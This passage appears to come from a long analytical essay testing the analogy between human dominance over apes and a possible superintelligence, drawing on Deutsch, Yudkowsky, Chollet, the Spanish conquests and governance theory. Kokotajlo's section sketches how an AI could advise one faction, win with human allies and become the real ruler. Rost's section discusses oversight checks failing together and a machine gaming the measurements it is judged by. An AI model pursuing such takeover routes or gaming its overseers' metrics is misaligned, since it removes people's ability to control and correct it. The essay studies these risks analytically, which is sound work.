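The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, makes the stronger claim that humans are universal explainers. According to Fourmilab's review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he thinks humans can in principle explain everything, either by guessing and criticising their guesses for long enough or by building the tools they need. Eliason's *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* quotes Deutsch's statement of the view he rejects, that our brains may be unable to understand most of reality, just as our senses can't detect neutrinos. The neutrino example fits Deutsch's own view, since physicists have built instruments that detect neutrinos and now understand a good deal about them.

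*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, argues that if people and thinking machines are both universal explainers, they do not differ qualitatively. Deutsch grants that people have limited speed and memory. He cites Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I," and says people can make up for these limits with computers, as they did for centuries with pencil and paper.

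Deutsch also believes that machines with general intelligence would be no more dangerous than people, according to the podcast listing *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*. Universality alone can't justify this, because two countries may be able to understand all the same things while one has a hundred times as many scientists, soldiers and factories as the other.

### A person with paper

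The theory of computation makes this argument more exact. In 1936 Alan Turing analysed what a human clerk does when calculating by fixed rules. The clerk reads a symbol, looks up the rule for it, writes another symbol, moves to a new place on the paper and keeps track of which step comes next. Turing described an imaginary machine that does only this, on an endless tape, and showed that a single "universal" machine could imitate all the others, given their rules on its tape. According to the Church-Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, such a machine can carry out any algorithm, and so can a patient person with enough paper.

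In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a 1998 exchange, Damien Sullivan uses this against the idea of a superintelligence that nobody could understand at all. He writes that people who expect to build one as a computer program rely on the Church-Turing thesis and "then assume the result does something beyond Turing-completeness". He readily accepts that there could be minds too fast for people to follow.

The blogger DragonGod develops the argument by comparing two kinds of machine. A finite state machine has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It can't check whether the brackets match in formulas of every possible length, because with enough open brackets it will run out of states to count them. A Turing machine can do this because it can write the count down. DragonGod thinks the human mind has crossed a similar divide, and that there is no further one to cross: "Once you make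 the jump to universality, there's nowhere higher to jump to." If a machine can compute something, a person can learn to compute it, with technological help if necessary. A superintelligence would think faster and hold more in mind, but these are quantitative advantages.

The amount of time involved makes a large difference to what this is worth. Suppose a machine carries out 10^15 operations a second, which a single high-end AI chip can do if the arithmetic need not be very precise. A person on paper might manage one a second. To reproduce one second of the machine's work, working day and night, the person would need

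10^15 seconds / (3.16 × 10^7 seconds per year) ≈ 32 million years

A person doing one step per second would need about 32 million years to finish a calculation of a million billion steps. That is about five times as long as the period since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Someone who made one mistake in every million steps would make a billion mistakes, and finding them would take more time. All 8 billion people could finish in about 35 hours if the work divided perfectly among them, but many calculations can't be divided because each step needs the result of the one before.

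The difference is still quantitative in theory, because the person would eventually get the same answer, but nobody lives for the 32 million years it would take. Someone who calculated nonstop for eighty years would complete about 2.5 billion operations, which the machine does in 2.5 millionths of a second. Any longer calculation is impossible for one person on paper, so a big enough advantage in speed becomes a qualitative advantage in the first sense, the ability to solve problems that the other side can't. If the problem is how to stop an attack, that advantage may also leave the slower side with no effective defence. Several of DragonGod's commenters make this point.

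The figure of 32 million years reflects how slow it is to imitate a computer by hand. It doesn't show that a machine of this speed would be cleverer than a person, because people don't have to copy a machine's method. The machine would take a second to add up all the whole numbers from 1 to 10^15 one at a time, but a person who knows that the numbers from 1 to *n* add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 can work out the answer by hand in a few minutes. Some estimates, though very uncertain, also put the human brain's own processing at around 10^15 operations a second. By those estimates, a person would need tens of millions of years to work through one second of their own brain's activity on paper.

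Speed also helps much more with some problems than with others. In Dvorsky and Naam's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Naam says that for NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through many towns, exponentially more computing power produces something like linear progress. The table shows how much larger a problem someone could solve in the same time with 10^15 times the speed.

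| How the work grows with the size *n* of the problem | What 10^15 times the speed allows |
|---|---|
| In proportion to *n* | A problem 10^15 times as large |
| In proportion to *n*³ | A problem 100,000 times as large |
| In proportion to 2^*n* | About 50 more items |

In the last row, each added item doubles the work, and 2^50 is about 10^15. DragonGod expects many useful kinds of thinking, including planning, to involve searches like this, and so doubts that speed and memory would give a superintelligence as much power as others think. This is good reason to doubt that a machine could find the perfect plan. But delivery companies manage without perfect routes, and a machine would only need a better plan than its opponents had.

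Deutsch answers that people can use computers as well as paper. With a computer as fast as the machine, a person could repeat its calculation in a second. But then the computer would be doing the work. A commenter in the discussion of Deutsch argues that the understanding would belong to the person and the pencil together, and that the person understands only what comes back into their own brain. If a person's tools can include a computer running any program, they can include a superintelligence. People could then understand anything a superintelligence could, but only because they had one as a tool.

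### Who is universal?

If universality is all or nothing, there should be a line between minds that have it and minds that don't. One of DragonGod's commenters asks whether a person with an IQ of 70 is a universal learner, then asks the same about 80 and 90. A sharp line among humans would mean that some people are not universal learners. If universality is a matter of degree, some mind may be able to have more of it than the most able human.

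The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel put a similar problem to Deutsch on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In a national survey of literacy, between 21 and 24 percent of American adults scored at the lowest level and could not reliably do tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. The survey is weaker evidence than it seems, because it tested English, which some of those adults were still learning, and measured what people had learned, not what they could learn with unlimited time. But nobody has tested people with unlimited time, so Deutsch's claim about what everyone could learn has no direct evidence either.

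Other critics say that even an ant's brain could in theory be a universal computer, but that this would not make the ant more capable. DragonGod answers that nobody can teach an ant to carry out an arbitrary algorithm, while people can learn to do it and invented it themselves. This is a real difference between people and ants, but it is less clear that people differ absolutely from chimpanzees in this way. One commenter suspects that chimpanzees are universal learners too, and that they fail at mathematics because of their short lives, small working memories and impatient teachers. DragonGod strongly disagrees. Strictly speaking, no person, animal or computer is a universal machine, because a universal machine needs unlimited memory.

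Yudkowsky treats generality as a matter of degree. He sets out his view in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works, and Chollet is an AI researcher who had argued that all intelligence is specialised. Yudkowsky compares methods of predicting a series of coin tosses. A very narrow method might always put the chance of heads at 73 percent. Laplace's rule of succession is more general because it learns from what it has seen. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the chance of heads at

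(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

This works for a coin with any bias, but it ignores the order of the tosses. After HTTHTTHTTHTT, with four heads and eight tails, it gives heads a 5/14 chance, or 36 percent. A person notices the pattern and is nearly certain that heads comes next. Solomonoff induction is a more general, ideal method that uses every program that could have produced the series and gives more weight to shorter ones. No ordinary computer can carry it out exactly, but it shows that there could be better predictors than people.

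People can miss a simple rule behind a sequence that looks random. Suppose we start with 7, multiply by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. This gives 6, and repeating the steps gives 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on. If we write H for numbers of 8 or more and T for smaller ones, the first sixteen letters, including the one for 7, are TTTHHHTHHHHTTTHT. Few people would discover the rule from the letters, but anyone who is told it can check it in a couple of minutes. A mind that saw such rules as easily as we see the repeating pattern in HTTHTTHTT would find many that we miss, though we could still understand them once it explained them.

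### Talents that no human has

Quality superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, might depend on abilities that people lack. *Superintelligence 5* reports that he explains it partly by comparing humans who have a particular cognitive capability with humans who do not. The summary suggests that researchers list feasible talents that no human has and work out what people could achieve with them.

In DragonGod's argument, people can replace any missing talent with a procedure, as mathematicians do when they use algebra to study four-dimensional shapes that they can't picture. But the procedure will often be too slow to be a real substitute. Someone with face blindness, for example, may have normal eyesight and intelligence but be unable to recognise her own sister by her face. She could learn to identify faces by measuring photographs and doing calculations, so the facts are all available to her,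 but she couldn't finish in time to recognise her sister walking past.

Nobody knows what talents people might be missing. One of DragonGod's commenters suggests the ability to master every field at once and work on millions of tasks in parallel, combining ideas that no single expert knows. DragonGod accepts that this might be "qualitatively huge" but doubts that it would equal the step from chimpanzee to human, because such a mind would probably solve problems sooner than people but might solve only those that people would eventually solve anyway.

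We may be poor judges of that. Another commenter asks which part of DragonGod's argument a chimpanzee living shortly before humans appeared could not have made about itself and an ant. A third compares languages to number systems. A notation that can express every whole number may seem complete to people who have never thought of fractions. DragonGod considers such arguments weak. They show that people would probably be equally confident in their own universality whether or not it was justified, though they don't show that any missing talents exist.

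Another commenter argues that humans are unlikely to be near the upper limit of intelligence. The commenter reasons that human brains have hardly changed since the first civilisations, so civilisation appeared about as soon as some humans were clever enough to create it. That would make humans roughly the least intelligent animals capable of it. This is doubtful, because *Homo sapiens* existed long before the first cities and may have been intelligent enough to build them much earlier. Even if the commenter is right, the argument shows only that much smarter minds are probably possible. Such a mind could do the same things better than we do without gaining any ability as new as language.

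### The air conditioner of 1517

Yudkowsky gives another example, which doesn't depend on one side lacking a talent. He imagines showing somebody in 1517 the design of an air conditioner. The machine compresses a gas, which makes it hot, and lets it lose heat outside the house. It then lets the fluid expand, which makes it cold enough to cool the air indoors. Nobody in 1517 knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure, so the person could study the whole design and still have no reason to think it would cool a room. Yudkowsky uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for cases like this, where one side can use strategies that the other would not recognise as solutions even if they were described to it in advance. He thinks the gap between people and chimpanzees is similar but much larger.

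The example supports both sides. People in 1517 had much the same brains as we do, so the gap is in knowledge. A teacher could have closed it in an afternoon by letting them feel a pump warm up as it compressed air. This fits Hanson's view that people can understand almost anything once someone explains it. But nobody in 1517 could have foreseen what the machine would do, so Yudkowsky is right that intelligent people can be unable to recognise a strategy.

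People can sometimes defend themselves against a strategy they could not have foreseen. A person from 1517 could not have foreseen an air conditioner, but could smash one with a hammer. Unforeseen harm can be deadly, though, if it comes before anyone understands it. In the Brazilian city of Goiânia in 1987, scavengers took a radioactive source from an abandoned clinic and sold it to a scrapyard. The owner liked the blue glow of the material inside and gave pieces to friends and relatives. About two weeks passed before a physicist measured the radiation and realised what it was. Four people died. The victims could easily have understood the danger if someone had explained it, and nobody had planned to harm them. A machine that knew more physics or biology than any person might find weapons that looked equally harmless.

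In both cases, people could understand the result after an explanation but could not foresee it. Finding a result is yet another ability. A commenter on DragonGod's post mentions proteins, which are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes. Biologists can easily understand a picture of a folded protein and test it against experiments, but no one can work out the shape of a long chain from its sequence unaided.

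The universality argument is strongest for understanding results that someone has already explained, but even there it has limits. A person reading 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 3 billion words in sixty years, so no individual could follow a longer explanation. People can use software to check long proofs, including some recent ones by AI systems, but knowing that a proof is correct is less than understanding it. In the discussion of Deutsch, a commenter says he could have taught his kindergarten self the steps of a logical calculation but could not have explained what group theory means for semiconductors. The child would have followed the rules without knowing why, and might not have noticed if he forgot them. A growing child can later learn the missing ideas, but an adult facing a much greater mind might not have time.

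The argument does not show that people could find what a greater mind finds within a useful time, or foresee what it will do. These two abilities matter most in a conflict, because a side that can't find good moves or anticipate its opponent's will usually lose. Vinding, Hanson and Deutsch give good reasons to doubt that a machine would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to chimpanzees. But people who could understand all of its methods might still learn about them too late.

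## The Spanish conquests: large differences in power without a difference in innate intelligence

Between 1519 and 1533, small groups of Spaniards brought down the two largest empires in the Americas. There is no good reason to think that Spaniards were born cleverer than Aztecs or Incas, so the conquests show how much power tools and organisation can bring without an advantage in innate intelligence. Comparing humans with apes can't show this, because humans are ahead in tools, organisation and innate intelligence.

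### Cortés in Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, some fifteen horses and a few cannon. The Aztec Empire had several million people. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, had perhaps 200,000 people and stood on an island in a lake, where Mexico City is now. The Aztecs ruled through local kings who paid them tribute, often resentfully. Tlaxcala, an independent state that had long been at war with the Aztecs, fought the Spaniards for 18 days and killed about a fifth of them. It then made peace and became the Spaniards' most important ally.

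In November the Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards into his capital. Cortés later wrote that he arrested Moctezuma within a week and governed the empire through him for months. The historian Camilla Townsend doubts this in *Burying the White Gods* (2003). The Spaniards depended on the city for food and had only one translator. She thinks the arrest came in April 1520, when a larger Spanish force landed on the coast to seize Cortés, who had sailed without permission. She also finds little evidence for the famous story that the Aztecs took him for a god.

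Cortés left some of his men in the capital, beat the new force in a night attack and recruited most of the survivors. Meanwhile the men he had left behind massacred Aztecs at a religious festival, and the city rebelled. On the night of 30 June 1520 the Spaniards fled along the causeways, losing at least 400 men. Smallpox struck the capital that autumn and apparently killed Moctezuma's successor. In May 1521 Cortés returned with a huge allied army and thirteen small warships, which Tlaxcalan workers had built for him. He cut off the city's drinking water, and it surrendered on 13 August.

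### Pizarro in Peru

In 1532, Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire with 168 men. The empire was larger than the Aztecs', but an epidemic had struck it and two brothers had just fought a civil war over the throne. The winner, Atahualpa, was camped with tens of thousands of soldiers near the town of Cajamarca. He agreed to meet Pizarro in the town square and brought several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards rushed out of the surrounding buildings, killed at least 2,000 people and took Atahualpa prisoner without losing any of their own men.

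The army outside the town did not counterattack, probably in part because its leaders feared for Atahualpa's life. For eight months he gave orders from captivity while his subjects collected gold and silver for his ransom. The Spaniards then killed him anyway and marched on the capital, Cuzco, with help from peoples who wanted to end Inca rule. In 1536 the Spaniards' puppet emperor, Manco Inca, rebelled. He destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements and besieged Cuzco for ten months but failed to retake it. The Spaniards did not capture the last Inca stronghold until 1572.

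The table gives estimates of the numbers on each side, which are very rough for the Indigenous armies.

| | Spaniards | Indigenous allies | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight from Tenochtitlan, 1520 | 1,000 to 2,000 | about 12,000 | 20,000 or more |
| Siege of Tenochtitlan, 1521 | about 1,000 | 50,000 to 200,000 | 80,000 to 300,000 |
| Ambush at Cajamarca, 1532 | 168 | few or none | 3,000 to 8,000, with an army nearby |
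| Capture of Cuzco, 1533 | 250 to 300 | 40,000 or more | 10,000 to 100,000 |

In the siege that ended the Aztec Empire, Spaniards made up at most 2 percent of the army that we call Spanish.

### What gave the Spaniards their advantage

Steel and horses made a great difference on open ground. An archer could shoot six arrows in the time a Spaniard took to fire a gun once, but most arrows did little harm to a man in metal armour, and a few horsemen with lances could scatter a crowd. Cortés reported that no Spaniard died in the first several weeks of his campaign before the siege. The advantage largely disappeared in narrow places. The Aztecs killed hundreds of Spaniards on the causeways, and at least twice an ambush in a gorge killed more than forty. Better weapons kept a few hundred men alive in hostile country but weren't enough to take a city of 200,000.

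Many historians therefore emphasise the Spaniards' allies. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight books on the conquests and finds that they have largely moved away from explanations based on technology and disease. In one of these books, Stefan Rinke treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples, some of whom joined the Spaniards for their own political ends. Matthew Restall, another of the writers reviewed, now regrets the phrase "native allies", because in many cases it was local leaders who formed the alliances.

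Townsend agrees that the Spaniards would have lost without allies, but she thinks technology explains why the allies stayed. Cortés burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages, and the Tlaxcalans could not protect their families from his horsemen. They could also see that ships would keep bringing more Spaniards. Her explanation is plausible, but the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and nobody knows how long they would have stayed loyal to a weaker partner.

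The role of disease is harder to judge. By some estimates, the first wave of smallpox in Mexico killed more than five million people. But it arrived only in 1520, after Cortés had entered the capital, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. In Peru, an epidemic may have caused the civil war by killing the previous emperor, though historians aren't certain which disease it was. Epidemics did much more to secure Spanish rule over the following century, because they killed most of the people who might have overthrown it.

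The Spaniards also knew more about conquest. They had practised on the Canary Islands and in the Caribbean, where they often seized the local ruler, and Pizarro knew what Cortés had done in Mexico. Atahualpa seems to have heard nothing about it. Experience can't explain everything, though, since many of Cortés's men had never been in a battle.

None of these advantages requires better brains. Townsend follows the biologist Jared Diamond in tracing the difference in technology to farming, which lets populations grow and some people specialise in crafts. The Fertile Crescent in the Middle East had wild wheat and peas that were worth farming from the start. In Mexico, people needed thousands of years to turn a wild grass with tiny ears into maize. Townsend (2019) makes the same point in *Fifth Sun*, writing that people in the Old World had been full-time farmers for ten thousand years. The conquered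 peoples also learned quickly. Within a generation of the conquest, Nahua students in Mexico were writing their own language in the Roman alphabet. The Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

### Kokotajlo's argument

In a 2020 blog post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used the conquests to argue that a machine might take over the world without being vastly superior to people. He was replying to the idea that a would-be conqueror needs more power than everyone else combined. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had, knew very little about the country, and had to fight other Spaniards as well as the Aztecs.

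Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain this. He asks us to imagine that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left. They would have known the country much better than he did, but Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered Mexico. He concludes that the Spaniards must also have had better strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes to experience.

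Kokotajlo draws a similar lesson for machines. An AI might advise one group in its conflicts with others, help it win, and gradually become the real ruler. It would not need to invent miraculous weapons or be able to persuade anyone of anything. Kokotajlo says he isn't a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read some history books and his overall opinion had not changed.

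He answers the objection about disease with a third case. Between 1506 and 1513, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Epidemics did not help him, and some of his opponents had more cannon than he did. But he wanted ports rather than empires, and his ships were better suited to fighting at sea. He also failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea route open to his rivals.

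Kokotajlo may also underestimate how often such expeditions failed. He denies that the conquistadors made many failed attempts and had only a few successes. In 1517, two years before Cortés, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba landed in Yucatán with about a hundred men, and the Maya killed roughly half of them. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Pedro de Alvarado's expedition to the northern Inca lands in 1534 met disaster in the Andean snow. These failures suggest that an observer in 1519 should have given Cortés poor odds.

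The strongest objection is that the Spaniards did not defeat these empires on their own. A simple model of combat, which the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, helps to show why this matters. If two equally skilled forces of sizes *A* and *B* fight until the smaller one is gone, and every fighter can attack any enemy, the larger force ends with

√(*A*² − *B*²)

survivors. Suppose that 100,000 Aztecs face 500 Spaniards who, thanks to their weapons, are worth 10,000 ordinary fighters. The Aztecs win and have about 99,500 survivors. Now suppose that the Spaniards join 100,000 of the Aztecs' enemies. Their side is worth 110,000, and it wins with a strength of about 46,000 left. The numbers are invented, and the model suits guns better than clubs and swords. But it shows how a group that would be crushed on its own can decide a contest between two evenly matched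 sides.

Kokotajlo can accept this, because he also attributes the conquests largely to diplomacy and expects an AI to use human allies. But the AI would still have to get from a shared victory to control over its allies, which is difficult. The Spaniards did this over decades, with thousands of settlers, the backing of an empire across the ocean and epidemics that killed most of the people who might have opposed them. Even then, Tlaxcala kept unusual privileges under Spanish rule. An AI would need its own way to gain control, such as making its allies unable to manage without it.

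Kokotajlo attributes the Spaniards' cunning to experience, but no AI will have experience of taking over the world. He suggests that greater intelligence might bring the same benefits. It might, but the conquests aren't evidence for this, because the two sides did not differ in intelligence. People today, who can study Atahualpa's defeat, also know far more about conquest than he did.

### Evidence for both sides

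The conquests weaken premise 2 of the species analogy, the claim that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent. They show that one side can gain enormous power over another without any difference in innate intelligence. If ten thousand years of farming could create such a large difference in power between equally intelligent peoples, part of the human advantage over apes probably comes from a similar source.

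The gap between Spaniards and Aztecs was tiny compared with the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and it was still large enough to decide who ruled Mexico. Premise 3 claims that a machine could be as far above people as people are above apes, but a machine might not need so large a lead to gain power over people. A moderate lead in weapons, planning and coordination might be enough, especially if people were already fighting each other.

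The Spaniards won even though the Aztecs soon understood their horses and guns. The Aztecs set stakes in the lake to trap the Spanish ships and fastened captured swords to poles to use against the horsemen, but they could not make steel or breed horses in the time they had. The Spaniards' advantage was qualitative only in the third sense, that their opponents had no effective defence, and they needed two years and many allies to gain even that.

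### States and firms as a defence

The Aztecs and Incas also had armies, tax collectors and governments, so institutions alone did not save them. Institutions may still be people's best defence against a more capable opponent, because they can already do things that no individual can. No one person knows how to build an entire airliner, but a firm can build one by dividing the work among thousands of people who each understand a part. Such a firm is a modest version of what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence.

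Institutions can also control people who know more than their overseers. Most patients can't judge how well a surgeon operates, but a hospital can compare death rates, ask other surgeons to review a case and stop the surgeon from operating. Checking a result is often easier than producing it, and rival experts have reasons to expose each other's mistakes. Some controls work even when overseers don't understand what the expert is doing. If a vault opens only with two keys, being clever doesn't help a thief who has just one.

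The East India Company shows both how powerful a firm can become and how a state can restrain it. In 1757 its officer Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal with about 3,000 troops, most of them Indian, against some 50,000. Clive had persuaded the ruler's commander to change sides. The Company went on to tax and govern much of India. Members of the British Parliament knew far less about India than the Company's directors did, but Parliament controlled the Company's charter and could change the law. It placed the Company under growing supervision from 1773 and took over its territories in 1858, most of a century later. The people of Bengal had no comparable power over the Company.

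Institutions can also make an attacker's work easier. When Pizarro captured Atahualpa, he gained some control over everyone who obeyed the emperor, and the Inca state gathered the ransom efficiently. Peoples without a single ruler often held out much longer. The last independent Maya kingdom fell in 1697, and the Mapuche of southern Chile, who adopted horses, stayed independent until the nineteenth century. A machine that could deceive or bribe the head of a centralised government would gain more than one that had to win over many separate councils and companies. But separate bodies are easier to set against one another, as Cortés found in Mexico.

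### Whether checks need comparable minds

All the overseers in these examples were human, and so were the people they oversaw. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government rely on an unstated assumption of "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern.

Rost imagines that people give a superintelligence a limited public role, such as monitoring treaties, and keep the legal right to dismiss it. The machine at least tries to do its job. Rost then asks whether the arrangement could meet six requirements:

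- *Legitimacy*: citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions.
- *Accountability*: it has to explain itself and can lose its position.
- *Corrigibility*: people can correct it or shut it down.
- *Non-domination*: it has no uncontrolled power to interfere in people's lives.
- *Subsidiarity*: it handles only what lower levels of government can't.
- *Resilience*: society can cope if it fails.

Rost first applies the requirements to existing institutions. A central bank knows more about money than the legislature does, but it publishes minutes, its governor has to testify, and politicians can choose a new one. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. In the European Union, national parliaments can object to proposed laws on matters they could handle themselves. In 2012 twelve of them objected to a law on the right to strike, and the European Commission withdrew it. But the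 Commission did not have to withdraw it, and the reason it gave was a lack of support among governments.

Rost finds structural failures in four of the six requirements when they are applied to a superintelligence. Better design might solve two of these failures, for example by having several machines check each other and independent reviewers enforce the limits of the machine's role. The other two, legitimacy and non-domination, would need new political theory. Rost also argues that checks which are independent today would fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to judge what the machine is doing.

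This last point is the most useful part of the paper. Suppose three independent checks each miss a serious abuse 20 percent of the time. All three miss it only 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). But if all three depend on the same experts, and those experts are fooled 20 percent of the time, all three miss it 20 percent of the time. Adding a fourth check that relies on the same experts would not help.

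Rost's general conclusion is weaker than it looks, because Rost defines a "radical" gap in ability as one large enough to undermine the mechanisms that keep existing institutions under control. It is then true almost by definition that a radical gap undermines them. Rost answers a different charge of circularity, that requirements drawn from democratic theory were bound to condemn a superhuman ruler, by pointing out that existing institutions get mixed results on those requirements. This reply doesn't establish how much more capable a machine would have to be before the mechanisms failed, or whether anyone will build one that capable.

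One of Rost's own examples also suggests that comparable minds are not enough to stop one person from keeping power. In an emergency, the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator for up to six months. In the traditional story, Cincinnatus won his war in 458 BC and resigned after sixteen days. Rost says the system worked because of social pressure, political consequences and the dictator's limited advantage in ability. But Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Neither needed a superior mind, because each had an army loyal to him. For a machine too, control of weapons, money and electricity may matter as much as the difference in intelligence.

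Some checks don't require people to follow the machine's reasoning. Rost suggests restricting a machine to tasks where people can judge the outcome, but warns that a very capable one might learn to influence the measurements. For instance, a machine rewarded for reducing reported crime might discourage people from reporting it. A rule like the two keys avoids this problem, but only if the machine can't persuade or trick the people who hold the keys.

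Several machines with different goals could watch each other and explain to people what they found. This would work best if people could verify the explanations, as Deutsch's view of human understanding implies they could. Otherwise, people would depend on at least one of the machines being honest. Gorillas are in a similar position. Courts and park rangers sometimes protect them well from poachers, but the gorillas have no say in it and can't do anything if people stop enforcing the law.

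## Exceptionally gifted people and the width of the human range

The Spaniards and the Aztecs were equally intelligent but had unequal tools. Gifted people, by contrast, live with the same society, tools and laws as everyone else and differ mainly in ability. If more intelligence brings more power (premise 4 of the species analogy), the most intelligent people should be unusually powerful.

### Chollet's argument

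François Chollet's 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, which Yudkowsky answered for MIRI, argues mainly that intelligence depends on its situation. Chollet says a person of great potential born 10,000 years ago would have learned a single language of a few thousand words and never learned to read. He compares improving a brain while its surroundings stay the same to trying to raise a factory's output by speeding up the conveyor belt.

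He supports this with the example of gifted people. If the brain were what limits us, he writes, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and "would take over the world". They don't, so he concludes that the environment is what limits us. He thinks a machine with a superhuman brain, living in our world in a human body, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does.

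A mind plausibly needs tools and teachers, given what happened to Franklin's men in the Arctic. But Chollet's conclusion also requires that people already get nearly everything they can from their present surroundings, so that extra intelligence would add little. Yudkowsky asks whether, in that case, technology will be no better in a hundred years than it is today. If it will be better, there are opportunities nobody has taken yet, and a faster or cleverer mind might take them sooner.

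Bottlenecks can still waste a lot of extra ability. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, and guesses that their progress might be only 50 times faster. A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law shows why the two numbers can differ so much. If a share *f* of the work can't go any faster and the rest goes *k* times as fast, the whole job goes

1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

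times as fast.

| Share of the work that can't go faster | Overall gain from brains 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 2% | 48 times |
| 0% | 1,000 times |

Yudkowsky's guess therefore implies that only about 2 percent of the work is waiting for something outside the researchers' heads. In medicine, where a single drug trial can take years, the share is probably much larger. Yudkowsky and Chollet disagree mainly about *f*, which must vary from field to field. A cleverer researcher might also reduce *f* by designing experiments that give answers sooner.

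### No free lunch

Chollet cites the "no free lunch" theorem to support his view that all intelligence is specialised. According to the theorem, no method of solving problems does better than chance when averaged over every possible problem. For example, there are eight possible sequences of three coin tosses. If we see the first two tosses and always predict that the third will match the second, we are right for four of the eight sequences. Any other rule would also be right for four, because each result for the first two tosses is followed by heads in one sequence and tails in another.

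But some problems come up more often than others in our world. Yudkowsky points out that after a coin lands heads a million times in a row, another head is much more likely than a tail. If tomorrow's weather matches today's on 75 percent of days, predicting the same weather as today is right 75 percent of the time. The theorem averages over worlds that mostly have no patterns, and on that average a human would do no better than an octopus. It can't explain why humans have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not, and it sets no limit on how much better than humans a machine could do in our world.

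### Why the cleverest humans may not be a guide

Yudkowsky's reply about gifted people matters more for the species analogy. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who offered Newton, Einstein and the mathematician John von Neumann as people who did fit Chollet's description. They solved extraordinary problems, though none took over the world. Yudkowsky himself answers that even these three barely differed from other people. Einstein's brain was not 100 times the normal size and did not run 10,000 times faster.

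Einstein is also unlikely to have had a complicated mental ability that other people lacked entirely. Suppose such an ability needs ten genes working together, and half the population carries each of them. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, so natural selection could rarely favour the combination. Yudkowsky concludes that complicated abilities either spread to nearly the whole species or never develop. He describes humans as occupying "one tiny little dot" in the space of possible minds.

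He then applies Chollet's reasoning to apes. The smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but this does not show that no human can reach the Moon. He points out that AlphaGo Zero needed only three days to surpass every human Go player, which von Neumann could not have done alone. This example has limits, since the program could easily play millions of games against itself, and nobody can run millions of drug trials or elections that way. But it is a counterexample to any general rule that machines cannot surpass the best human.

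Yudkowsky writes that he can easily imagine a world where a mind far beyond von Neumann's could do a great deal, even though von Neumann himself achieved only what he did. A world where it couldn't is just as easy to imagine, so his reply removes Chollet's main evidence against premise 4 without supplying any for it.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between the two. He agrees with Chollet that people who changed history seldom did so through intelligence alone, and mentions William James Sidis, a famous prodigy who entered Harvard at 11 but spent much of his adult life in routine office jobs and died at 46. But while Chollet thinks science advances at a steady rate however many people and tools it has, Barak thinks it has sped up, because scientists use each advance to make the next one. For example, quantum physics helped engineers build computers, which physicists now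 use for simulations.

Barak therefore expects that even a simulated population of average humans would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than ours. That would be a quantitative advantage, and no single member would have to be a genius. He also doubts that it helps to think of AI systems as a new species, and compares doing so to explaining the weather by gods. He would worry about any powerful technology whose behaviour people can't predict, whether or not it counts as intelligent.

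### The top 1 percent

Sidis and Einstein are single cases, but the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971, follows more than 5,000 talented people through their lives. Its researchers found most of them by giving the SAT, a university entrance test for students of about 17, to children of 12 or 13. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, the SAT is hard enough to tell exceptional children apart. On a test for their own age, a child who is one in a hundred and a child who is one in ten thousand might both get every answer right. Lubinski (2006) describes the study's most able group, who scored in the top 0.01 percent for their age in mathematical or verbal reasoning before they were 13. On an IQ scale, the top 1 percent begins at about 135 and the top 0.01 percent at about 156.

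Lubinski and Benbow (2021) conclude that differences in ability still matter within the top 1 percent, and that the threshold above which intelligence supposedly stops mattering is an illusion. They divided more than 2,300 participants from the top 1 percent into quarters by their SAT scores at 13, and compared their achievements more than 25 years later. One of these achievements was a doctorate, which fewer than 2 percent of the general population earn. They stress that such studies have to run long enough, because people need years to acquire the expertise for outstanding work.

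*Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) reports on 1,650 participants in the top 1 percent of mathematical reasoning, about four decades after they took the test. By then 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university, 2.3 percent were top executives at famous or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4 percent were attorneys at major firms or organisations. Very high ability greatly improved the odds of such a career, since a random group of Americans would reach far lower rates. But the three rates add up to only 8.8 percent, so at least 91 percent of the group held none of these positions. Tenured professors, the largest of the three groups, also don't have much power over other people.

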